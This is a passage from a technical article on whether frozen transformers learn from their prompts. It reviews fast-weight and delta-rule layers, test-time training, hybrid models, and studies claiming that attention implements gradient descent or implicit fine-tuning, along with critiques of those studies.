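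Showing that an update is a gradient step proves little by itself, because every possible update is one under some loss. Adding any matrix $A$ to $S$, for example, is a gradient step on the loss $-\langle S, A\rangle$. *Nested Learning* shows that the additive rule is also a gradient step, on the loss $-\langle Sk, v\rangle$, which falls as the output $Sk$ grows in the direction of $v$. The choice of loss matters more. The additive rule's loss has no minimum, so repeating a pair makes the output grow without limit, whereas the delta rule's loss measures an error that each repetition brings closer to zero. This is improvement with experience of the kind that Simon and Mitchell required, and it happens in $S$ while the weights from training stay fixed.

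The two rules also differ in whether an update depends on the current fast weights. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains that it does under the delta rule but not under the additive rule. With the delta rule, what the matrix already holds therefore affects how the next example changes it.

Later designs add a forget gate, a factor $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old contents before each write:

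$$
S_t = g_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{T}
$$

When $g_t = 1$, this is the delta rule, multiplied out. The best-known layer of this type is Gated DeltaNet. If its gate stays at 0.99, a stored value keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500, unless something renews it. *What Broke & Why* adds that Gated DeltaNet must scale its keys to length one to remain stable. The algebra supports this, since an update multiplies the recall error by $1 - \beta\lVert k\rVert^2$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0 for a key of length one but $-3$ for a key of length two, so each write with the longer key would triple the size of the error instead of removing it.

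### Layers that train a small network while reading

The matrix $S$ is a very simple model, one that predicts a value by multiplying a key. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced it with a model $f$ of any kind, with weights $W$. They tried a linear model and a small neural network with two layers. As the text goes by, gradient descent trains $W$ to predict one transformed version of each token from another:

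$$
\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t\rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)
$$

The matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ have the same roles as $W_K$ and $W_V$. Ordinary training sets them in advance, which determines what the inner model trains on. The layer outputs $f(\theta_Q x_t; W_t)$, the updated inner model's prediction for a third version of the token. Sun and colleagues call this a test-time training layer because the inner model trains even when the language model is in use. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies the same kind of layer to video.

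The layer is mathematically identical to linear attention when its inner model is linear and starts at zero, and every gradient is taken at that starting point. Sun and colleagues proved this and checked it on a model with 125 million parameters, where both versions reached a perplexity of 15.23. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) They then made a series of changes to the layer that lowered its perplexity to 11.09. The largest gain, 1.70, came from updating $W$ after every 16 tokens and computing the next gradients from the new $W$, instead of using the same starting point for all 2,048 tokens. So the layer predicts better if each step of inner training can build on the steps before it.

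Sun and colleagues also tested whether their models' predictions kept improving as the models read, and compared the results with those of a transformer and of Mamba, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory. Later tokens in a book should be easier to predict because more text comes before them. The transformer and both versions of the new layer kept improving throughout a context of 32,000 tokens, but Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. The largest models had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the version with a neural network inside was slow to run, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works at the size of current products.

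Sun and colleagues call $W$ "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", although they also use the words "training" and "weights". The parameters are the $\theta$s, which stay fixed while the model reads. The starting value $W_0$ may also be learned during training, and $W$ is reset to it for each new text.

*Nested Learning*, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, takes the opposite view and counts the memory of a recurrent layer among the model's parameters. It orders the parts of a model by how often they change. A transformer has parts only at the two extremes, since attention responds to every token and the feed-forward weights never change after training. On this view, pretraining is also in-context learning, with the whole training set as its context. The paper classes test-time training layers as in-context learning because what they acquire disappears with the context. It classes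 Titans the same way. Titans is an earlier design, with Behrouz as lead author, in which the memory is a deeper network whose starting state is learned in pretraining.

If update speed separates weights from activations, a model could also have parts that update at speeds in between. *Nested Learning* proposes a chain of feed-forward blocks in which each block updates after more tokens than the one before. An engineer can initialize these blocks with the feed-forward weights of an existing transformer. As the internal learning rate approaches zero, the result approaches the original frozen model, so freezing is one end of a scale of learning rates. The paper's combined model, Hope, joins this chain to a version of Titans in which the networks that produce keys, values and learning rates also change in response to the text.

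Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on three text-classification tasks in which new classes kept being added. One task, CLINC, covers 150 kinds of request that users make to a digital assistant. Hope was more accurate than the other methods they compared, including in-context learning in an ordinary transformer. The test was not independent, because they also designed Hope.

### What "frozen" covers in released models

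Delta-rule layers have moved from research papers into large models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and publicly available weights. According to its model card, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use a form of full attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) identifies Kimi Delta Attention as the model's linear attention. *Kimi Linear*, a technical report from October 2025, introduced this layer type, which extends Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what the memory forgets. The Kimi Team claimed that its mix of Kimi Delta Attention and full attention layers was the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons.

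*What Broke & Why* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is similar, with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of such hybrids, also cites Nemotron-H, which combines attention with Mamba layers, and IBM's Granite 4.0. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* places Mamba-2 in the same family of fast-weight models.

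*Who Asks, Who Answers* finds that in a hybrid model, the full-attention layers look up earlier text using queries that the linear layers help build. The fast weights in the linear layers therefore affect what the model searches for in its exact copy of the text, in addition to storing a compressed copy.

The downloaded copy of K3 contains its slow weights, which no prompt changes. During a session, the running model also has matrices that depend on what the user has written, and each new token's activations pass through them. If weights are only the numbers that training fixes, these matrices are activations and K3's weights are frozen. But if weights include any number in a matrix that multiplies activations on the way to the output, a prompt changes some of K3's weights at every token. Both descriptions of the computation are correct. Anyone who defines learning as requiring a change in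 weights therefore needs to specify which meaning they intend, because a session with K3 meets that requirement only under the second.

We can't tell from either reading how long the effect lasts, and a memory that resembles weights is not necessarily more durable than one that doesn't. An ordinary cache keeps the first sentence of a session intact until somebody deletes it. In a layer with a forget gate, the same sentence may fade long before the session ends. The delta rule can also erase information immediately, as in the table above, where the 3 can't be recovered from the final 5 that replaced it.

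This makes fast weights harder to rewind. An operator can return an ordinary cache to an earlier point in a conversation by deleting the later entries. But the operator can't recover an earlier state from a matrix that later text has overwritten, and must either have saved a copy or run the model over the earlier text again. That is presumably why Kimi's announcement says its delta layers pose "new challenges for conventional prefix caching", the practice of reusing stored state when two prompts begin with the same text.

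### Storing examples instead of rewriting a matrix

None of this applies directly to GPT-3, which has softmax attention and no matrix $S$. The product can't be regrouped with a softmax in between. Many linear transformers replace the exponential function with a simpler one that allows regrouping, but $S$ would need infinitely many columns to reproduce the exponential exactly. A defender of the strict view can therefore say that an ordinary transformer builds nothing from its prompt, and that it stores the examples unchanged and looks up the most similar ones when it is given a question.

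This is a fair description of a single head, and Sun and colleagues turned it into a theorem. They proved that softmax attention gives the same output as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method that predicts by averaging stored answers according to how similar each stored case is to the new one:

$$
f(q) = \frac{\sum_{j} \kappa(k_j, q)\, v_j}{\sum_{j} \kappa(k_j, q)}, \qquad \kappa(k, q) = e^{k^{T}q}
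$$

The method is nonparametric, meaning it has no weights to adjust and uses the data itself to make each prediction. The simplest such method, nearest neighbour, gives a new case the answer of the most similar stored case.

*Nested Learning* treats the same formula as the solution to a regression problem. For each query, attention returns the vector $m$ that minimizes the weighted squared error $\sum_j \kappa(k_j, q)\,\lVert v_j - m\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average above. A delta-rule layer reduces a similar error in small steps and keeps the result, whereas softmax attention solves its problem exactly and starts again for each query.

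Machine-learning researchers have counted storing examples as learning for decades. Mitchell's textbook covers nearest neighbours in a chapter on "instance-based learning". Sun and colleagues note that in standard software packages, a learner needs only to be able to train and predict. For the nearest-neighbour method, training adds the examples to a list, as the cache does. If learning required changed parameters, instance-based methods would not count as learning.

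A nearest-neighbour method can answer cases that match none of its stored examples, whereas Dietterich's database can answer only questions it already contains. The method's answers depend on a measure of similarity that the examples don't imply, so it makes the kind of inductive leap Dietterich asked for. An engineer usually chooses that measure, but in a transformer, pretraining sets it through $W_K$ and $W_Q$. The quality of the leap therefore depends heavily on the frozen weights, even when its content comes from the prompt.

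*Nested Learning* borrows from neuropsychology a distinction between memory, which is a change that an input causes, and learning, which is the process of acquiring "effective and useful memory". A sceptic could argue that appending every key-value pair to a list, without selection, looks more like memory than learning. In the first layer, each entry describes little besides its own token. But from the second layer on, the head computes keys and values from activations that attention has already mixed with earlier tokens, so the entry at the end of the third solved puzzle can reflect all three. The paper itself calls what transformers do nonparametric in-context learning.

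An attention head that takes a weighted average of the answers stored from the prompt can't return a value outside their range. Suppose a prompt contains two examples of the rule $y = 3x$, with answers 3 for $x = 1$ and 6 for $x = 2$. For $x = 4$, the head must return something between 3 and 6, while a learner that has worked out the factor 3 returns 12. A single head of this kind couldn't have matched the accuracy on unseen linear functions in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, so those transformers must have combined several heads and layers into a better procedure.

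## Can a transformer carry out gradient descent as it reads?

The better procedure could be gradient descent itself. Several research groups have trained small transformers on problems that statisticians solved long ago, to compare the transformers with textbook algorithms. If a frozen transformer can take gradient steps on the examples in its prompt, its activations go through the same kind of update as weights do in training. A defender of the strict view then has to explain why only the update to the weights counts as learning.

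The claim that a transformer can carry out gradient descent as it reads has three parts. Weights that make it do so must exist, ordinary training must produce them, and the trained model must follow the same procedure on data unlike its training data. Each part needs its own evidence. Cotter and Conwell's proof about recurrent networks, for example, covered only the first part.

### Linear functions as a test bed

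Most of this research uses in-context linear regression, a task that Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford University gave to transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). For each prompt, a program draws a list $w$ of 20 random numbers, which defines a linear function, and a series of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each also a list of 20 random numbers. The answer to input $x_i$ is $y_i = w^T x_i$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The transformer isn't given $w$. It reads inputs and answers in turn and has to predict each answer before reading it.

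Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights from scratch only on this task, with no text. Each of the 500,000 training steps used 64 new functions, for a total of 32 million. They then froze the weights, gave the model new functions and compared it with least squares, the method that chooses the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. When the answers contain no noise, least squares needs only 20 examples to recover a function of 20 numbers exactly.

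The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. Averaging the answers of the nearest examples in the prompt did far worse. The transformer also can't have just recalled a function from training, because even the closest of the 32 million training functions would have left an error of about 0.2.

The same method worked for harder functions. One transformer learned to predict the outputs of small random neural networks from 100 examples, with an error of 0.17. A small network of the same design, trained on those 100 examples by a variant of gradient descent, had the same error. So the frozen transformer did as well as a learner that changed its weights, although equal accuracy doesn't show that the two worked the same way.

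### One gradient step as an attention sum

A small example shows how attention could take a gradient step. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and asks for the answer to 3. A learner that predicts $wx$ starts with $w = 0$ and uses the squared error averaged over the $N = 2$ examples, with a factor of one half:

$$
L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2
$$

$$
\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-2)\cdot 1 + (0-4)\cdot 2\big] = -5
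$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, the learner moves to $w = 0 + 0.2 \cdot 5 = 1$ and predicts 3 for the input 3. The same prediction comes from a formula without $w$ in it. Because the learner starts at zero, its prediction for a query $x_q$ after one step is

$$
\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i x_i\Big)\,x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i\,(x_i x_q) = 0.1\,(2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6) = 3
$$

The sum in the middle is linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. The bracket on the left is the matrix of fast weights from the previous section, which here is a single number.

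Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote out the weights of a linear attention layer that does this for inputs of any size. Each example is one token, with the input $x_i$ stacked on top of the answer $y_i$. The query token has the new input on top and a zero below. The layer's matrices are

$$
W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
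W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I
$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $W_0$ is the starting value of the linear model, zero in the example. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ zero out the answer, so the layer compares inputs only with inputs. $W_V$ turns each example into the starting model's error on it, $W_0 x_i - y_i$. $P$ multiplies the sum by the step size, and the layer adds the result to each token. In the example, the lower entry of the query token goes from 0 to $-3$, and a final multiplication by $-1$ gives the prediction.

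The layer also lowers the answers in the example tokens from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the parts that $w = 1$ leaves unexplained. A second layer of the same kind uses these remainders to add $0.1\,(1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 6) = 1.5$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. A second gradient step gives the same prediction, since it moves $w$ to 1.5. Each further layer halves the prediction's distance from 6, the least-squares answer.

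Ordinary training updates a model on fixed data. These layers reach the same predictions by updating their working copy of the data, leaving the model implicit. Although the number $w$ appears nowhere in these layers, as a sceptic can point out, the second layer's contribution depends on what the first has already accounted for, just as the second step of training depends on the first.

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction for the ordinary transformer, with feed-forward networks. One layer can copy numbers from one token to another, multiply matrices, divide, or add scaled vectors. A short chain of these operations performs a gradient step on one example. Another chain performs an exact update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large values of $w$. This second chain needs longer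 activation vectors, whose length grows with the square of the number of input variables.

A transformer can therefore run gradient descent, but proving this doesn't show which algorithm a trained model uses, because a transformer can carry out several.

### Does training find these weights?

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on a single linear attention layer. Each prompt contained 10 examples, and each input was 10 numbers between $-1$ and 1. They trained the layer from small random weights to reduce its squared error on the query, using new functions at every step. The training loss did not refer to gradient descent. For comparison, they took one gradient step from zero, with the step size that gave the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

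The trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss. On 10,000 new tasks, their predictions were almost identical, and so were the linear functions behind them, which the researchers found by measuring how each prediction changed with the query. The weights affect the output of such a layer only through the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^T W_Q$, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Once the researchers corrected for this scale factor, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged.

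Matching weights are much better evidence than matching answers, but a single linear layer can't do much else. Later proofs showed that a gradient step is the best such a layer can do on this kind of task, so successful training had to produce one. One step is also a poor solution. A formula in Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, implies that with 40 examples of a function of 20 numbers, the best single step leaves an error of 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the 12-layer transformer.

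With more layers, von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their explanation was a variant that they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$
x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^T)\,x_j
$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. A model that applied one layer twice matched two steps of GD++ almost perfectly. For a model with five different layers, the researchers had to tune a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Its predictions then matched GD++ too, but averaging its weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss, so the evidence for this deeper model comes only from its behaviour.

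The construction also assumes that each token holds an input together with its answer, whereas in text a question and its answer are separate tokens. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer model matched the loss of only one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seemed to copy each input and its answer into a single token, which left only the second layer for the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long, and it succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer.

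Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers and compared only their predictions with those of known algorithms. On functions of 8 numbers, a 16-layer model's predictions closely matched those of least squares. With fewer than 8 examples, many functions fit the prompt perfectly, and the model's predictions matched the one least squares gives, which has the shortest $w$. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the predictions instead matched ridge regression with the best penalty for that amount of noise.

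Among shallower models, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. A one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close even to that. A transformer's size therefore affects which algorithm it resembles, so "transformers learn by gradient descent" is too general.

They also looked inside a trained transformer for two quantities that appear in many algorithms for this problem: the sum of each input times its answer, which is 10 in the example above, and the least-squares $w$, which is 2. They froze the transformer and trained small networks, called probes, to read these quantities from its activations. The probes recovered the sum from around layer 7 and $w$ from around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. Probes did much worse on a control model trained on one fixed function, which it did not have to infer.

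So this transformer's activations contain something like an explicit $w$, unlike those of the layers that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Linear probes also did worse than probes with a hidden layer, so the model stores these quantities less directly than the constructions do. Akyürek and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

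### Faster than gradient descent

Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, which makes it slow on some problems. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.01, the first step removes all of the error in the first direction but only 1% of the error in the second, and 37% of the error in the second direction remains after 100 steps. First-order methods such as gradient descent use only the gradient, while second-order methods avoid this slowness by also using the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes in each direction.

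Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared transformers with a second-order method, iterative Newton. With the inputs now as the rows of $X$, it needs the matrix $S = X^T X$ and improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$:

$$
M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^T y
$$

In the worked example, $S$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, $X^T y$ is 10, and $M$ should approach $1/5$. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the first prediction is 3, the same as for gradient descent:

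| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining fraction of the error at each step, while Newton's method squares it, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256. The fourth prediction from Newton's method is therefore as good as gradient descent's eighth, and its fifth is as good as gradient descent's sixteenth.

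Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on the Stanford task and retrained its output stage after each layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In the middle layers, each additional layer improved the predictions about as much as three more iterations of Newton's method would. Gradient descent could produce similar predictions, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth. Some single layers matched hundreds of steps, so the transformer can't be doing plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

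They repeated the comparison on inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, and the directions changed with every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer's accuracy still matched that of Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as on ordinary inputs.

Other second-order methods fit the model's layers about as well as iterative Newton, so Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate "some second-order method". They also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations, but the proof is for a version without the softmax or the mask that blocks later tokens.

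The two accounts overlap. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Vladymyrov and colleagues found in 2024 that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton and converge as fast. Fu and colleagues accept that this supports their own claim. Which account is right matters little to the dispute about learning, because both describe a procedure that starts with a poor fit to the examples and improves it from layer to layer.

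A model's memory affects how it learns in context. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory of fixed size, on the same task. It was much less accurate than the transformer and fitted recent examples better than earlier ones. A learner that takes one gradient step on each example and then discards the example would show the same pattern. Fu and colleagues suggest that a transformer can run more complex algorithms because it can access every example in its cache.

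### Repeating a step

Another way to speed up gradient descent is to build what is known about the inputs into the step. In the example, a step size of 0.4 would have given 6 at once, because 0.4 is one divided by the mean squared input, 2.5. With many directions, a matrix $A$, the preconditioner, does this for all of them together:

$$
w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta A\,\nabla L(w)
$$

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* that Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best weights for one linear attention layer perform a single step of this kind. The ideal $A$ is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. But $A$ is part of the frozen weights, so it has to suit all prompts. The model therefore learns the typical spread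 of inputs during training and learns the particular function from its prompt.

Gatmiry and colleagues extended the result to looped transformers, which apply the same layer several times. They proved that the best weights for a linear version carry out one preconditioned step per loop. They also proved that training approaches these weights if the inputs are uncorrelated and some entries of the matrices stay at zero. These were the first such guarantees beyond a single layer. The theorem about the best weights applies only to extremely long prompts, and by its formula, two loops on inputs of 10 numbers require at least 655 million examples in the prompt.

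Huang and colleagues pointed out that the guaranteed accuracy is no higher than a single step already achieves. Using tighter estimates, they proved that looping helps when the number of examples is only somewhat larger than the number of inputs.

Their main result concerns a model that writes down its intermediate results, as language models do when they reason in steps. A single linear attention layer reads the examples and writes its current estimate of $w$ as a new token in the context, where anyone can read it. The layer then reads that token along with the examples and writes a better estimate. Each new token is the result of one gradient step, so a model with one layer can take many steps. The number of steps it needs for a nearly exact answer grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

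The researchers trained this model on correct sequences of gradient steps, so it learned gradient descent by imitation. The proof shows that training can teach the procedure, but not that a model would find it if trained only on questions and answers.

### What the softmax adds

Most of these proofs leave out the softmax, which nearly all large language models use in at least some layers. When von Oswald and colleagues put it back, a single layer could no longer match a gradient step on regression. They showed that two attention heads can roughly cancel the softmax's distortion by subtracting one output from the other.

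Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, argue that softmax attention carries out a different kind of gradient descent. They studied classification, where the model has to assign a point to one of several classes after it reads labelled points, all at distance one from the origin. If $y_i$ marks the class of example $i$, one gradient step from zero gives each class a score proportional to $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^T x_q)$. Kernel gradient descent replaces the product $x_i^T x_q$ with another measure of similarity, which lets the learner draw curved boundaries between classes. With an exponential measure, the scores become

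$$
c\,\sum_{i} y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^T x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^T x_q/\sigma^2}}
$$

Softmax attention computes this expression. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $c$ scales the step. The researchers interpret the division by the total as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. They report that trained softmax layers behaved like this step and were more accurate than linear layers on difficult versions of the task.

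Apart from the factor $c$, this is the Nadaraya-Watson average from the previous section. For one layer, "takes a gradient step" and "averages the answers of similar examples" describe the same arithmetic, and a sceptic may prefer the second description. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this for their own construction, but reply that the equivalence holds only for a single layer. In a deeper model, later layers work on answers that earlier ones have already corrected, as with the remainders 1 and 2 above, and one average over the original answers can't do that. So the argument that transformers learn by optimisation depends mainly on models with several layers.

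### Data unlike the training data

A model could fit its training range well without following any general procedure. Garg and colleagues tested for this with prompts their training program would almost never produce. The table gives the transformer's error after 40 examples. Least squares makes no error in any of these cases.

| Change to the prompts | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 directions | 0.0006 |
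| Each input entry keeps one sign in all examples, but not in the query | 0.004 |
| $w$ three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs half as large | 0.013 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

The model predicted well even when the query lay far from all the examples, as in the third row, where a nearest-neighbour method would have failed. The transformer trained on small neural networks could also predict linear functions, which it had not been trained on. After 50 examples, its error on linear functions was 0.05, compared with 0.04 for a neural network trained on the same examples. But tripling the inputs raised the linear-function model's error nearly a thousandfold, so that model had not acquired least squares as a general method.

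Gradient descent can fail in the same way. Tripling the inputs in the worked example while keeping the rule $y = 2x$ gives the pairs $(3, 6)$ and $(6, 12)$. The gradient at $w = 0$ is now $-45$, so a step size of 0.2 moves $w$ to 9, far past the correct value of 2, and the next step moves it even farther away. Gradient descent reaches the answer only if the step size times the mean squared input is less than 2. Tripling the inputs raises that product from 0.5 to 4.5. Huang and colleagues prove that their model works on inputs with a different spread from those in training, under a condition of this form.

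A large error on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't rule out gradient descent with a step size fixed by training. A better test is whether the model's errors match the algorithm's. In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the loss of the single trained layer rose with the size of the inputs exactly as the loss of one gradient step did. They also applied the layer up to 50 times in a row, although it had been trained to be applied only once. Both the layer and the repeated gradient steps diverged, but both improved steadily when the researchers reduced the updates by a quarter. The deeper models also followed GD++ on unfamiliar data, but less closely far from the training range, especially when each layer had its own weights.

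Fu and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of uneven inputs they tested it on, so their test can't show whether ordinary softmax transformers follow one algorithm both inside and outside their training range. The evidence that a model does so is therefore strongest for a single linear layer, which is also the model least like GPT-3.

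## Do large language models learn from prompts in this way?

GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text, not on regression problems, so the results on linear functions don't show how it uses a prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a GPT-style language model implicitly fine-tunes itself as it reads the examples in its prompt. If so, a prompt has much the same effect as a short training run on the same examples, and a defender of the strict view can object only that the model doesn't save the result.

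### Attention as implicit fine-tuning

The argument starts from a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$. Gradient descent on earlier inputs $x_i'$ adds an outer product to the matrix for each of them. One factor is the input, and the other is an error signal $e_i$, the gradient at the layer's output times minus the learning rate. The trained layer computes

$$
\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i'^{T}\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^{T}x)
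$$

The last sum is linear attention, as in the worked example of one gradient step, here with the error signals as values. A trained layer therefore gives the same output as an untrained layer that attends to the training examples.

Dai and colleagues apply this identity in reverse. They drop the softmax and split a head's attention into two parts, one for the tokens of the question, $X$, and one for the tokens of the examples, $X'$:

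$$
W_V X (W_K X)^T q + W_V X' (W_K X')^T q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q
$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the head would apply without examples (ZSL stands for "zero-shot learning"). The examples add $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ to this matrix, as fine-tuning would add an update. Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x_i'$ "meta-gradients".

The algebra is compatible with implicit fine-tuning but doesn't show that it happens. In the first formula, $e_i$ comes from comparing an output with the correct answer, but the values in the second formula don't come from such a comparison. As with the additive rule for fast weights, the loss behind this update need not measure how badly the model does the task.

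### Comparing a prompt with a training run

Dai and colleagues tested two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. In SST2, for example, the models classify a sentence as positive or negative, and in AGNews they classify a news item by topic. Each model received up to 32 examples, either in its prompt or as training data. To keep the comparison fair, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one training step per example, in the order of the prompt.

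| Prompt compared with fine-tuning | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Agreement in ranking the example tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0 for random rankings |

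The two similarities are cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The last row is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings.

A "correction" in the first row is a question that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. The high percentages are less impressive than they look. On SST2, the smaller model got 91.8% of these questions right when given examples in its prompt, but it also got 92.7% of all questions right that way. Any method that accurate would probably get most of them right, however it worked. The other scores are above their baselines but far below 1.

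The accuracy results also count against the claim. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while the examples in the prompt raised it to 92.7%. The prompt did better than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. If reading the examples amounted to this kind of fine-tuning, the two should have scored about the same.

Dai and colleagues also borrowed momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging recent gradients, and added a similar average of past values to attention. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they point out that the change makes attention favour recent tokens, which was already known to help language models, so the gain doesn't depend on their theory.

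### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that output is $z$, and that the prompt adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$. Let both be at right angles to $z$ and to each other, and let each have a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. The two changes have nothing in common, so their similarity should be 0. But both new outputs are twice as long as $z$, and after scaling the changes become

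$$
\frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad \text{with cosine } \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14
$$

The scaling gives both changes the same $-z$, which counts as similarity. Large unrelated changes can therefore score 0.25, higher than either model's score in the table. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without scaling, its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

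They then ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. Over five tasks, its average similarity in attention output was 0.088, compared with 0.086 for the trained model, so this score doesn't detect anything specific to in-context learning. On a corrected measure of attention within the question, however, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, so Deutch and colleagues' claim that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones is too broad.

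Information also moves through the layers differently in the two processes. During a forward pass, layer 10 can use only what the layers below it have computed, so it has no access to the error at the model's final output. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to layer 10 depends on that error, which the gradient carries back through all the later layers.

Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token and is updated using only the error in its own prediction. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 on the corrected attention measure. The scores are still low, and the new method makes larger updates, which may explain part of the gain.

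These results are evidence against the claim that a transformer imitates fine-tuning of its own weights, layer by layer, but not against the claim from the regression experiments that it runs gradient descent on a much smaller model, such as $wx$, that exists only in its activations. Deutch and colleagues stress that researchers use "gradient descent" to describe both processes.

### Constructed weights and real ones

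Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenged both claims because the regression transformers were trained only on prompts full of examples of the same kind of task they would later face. Language models train on text that seldom has that form, so the regression results show that a transformer can learn this way but don't establish that pretraining makes it do so.

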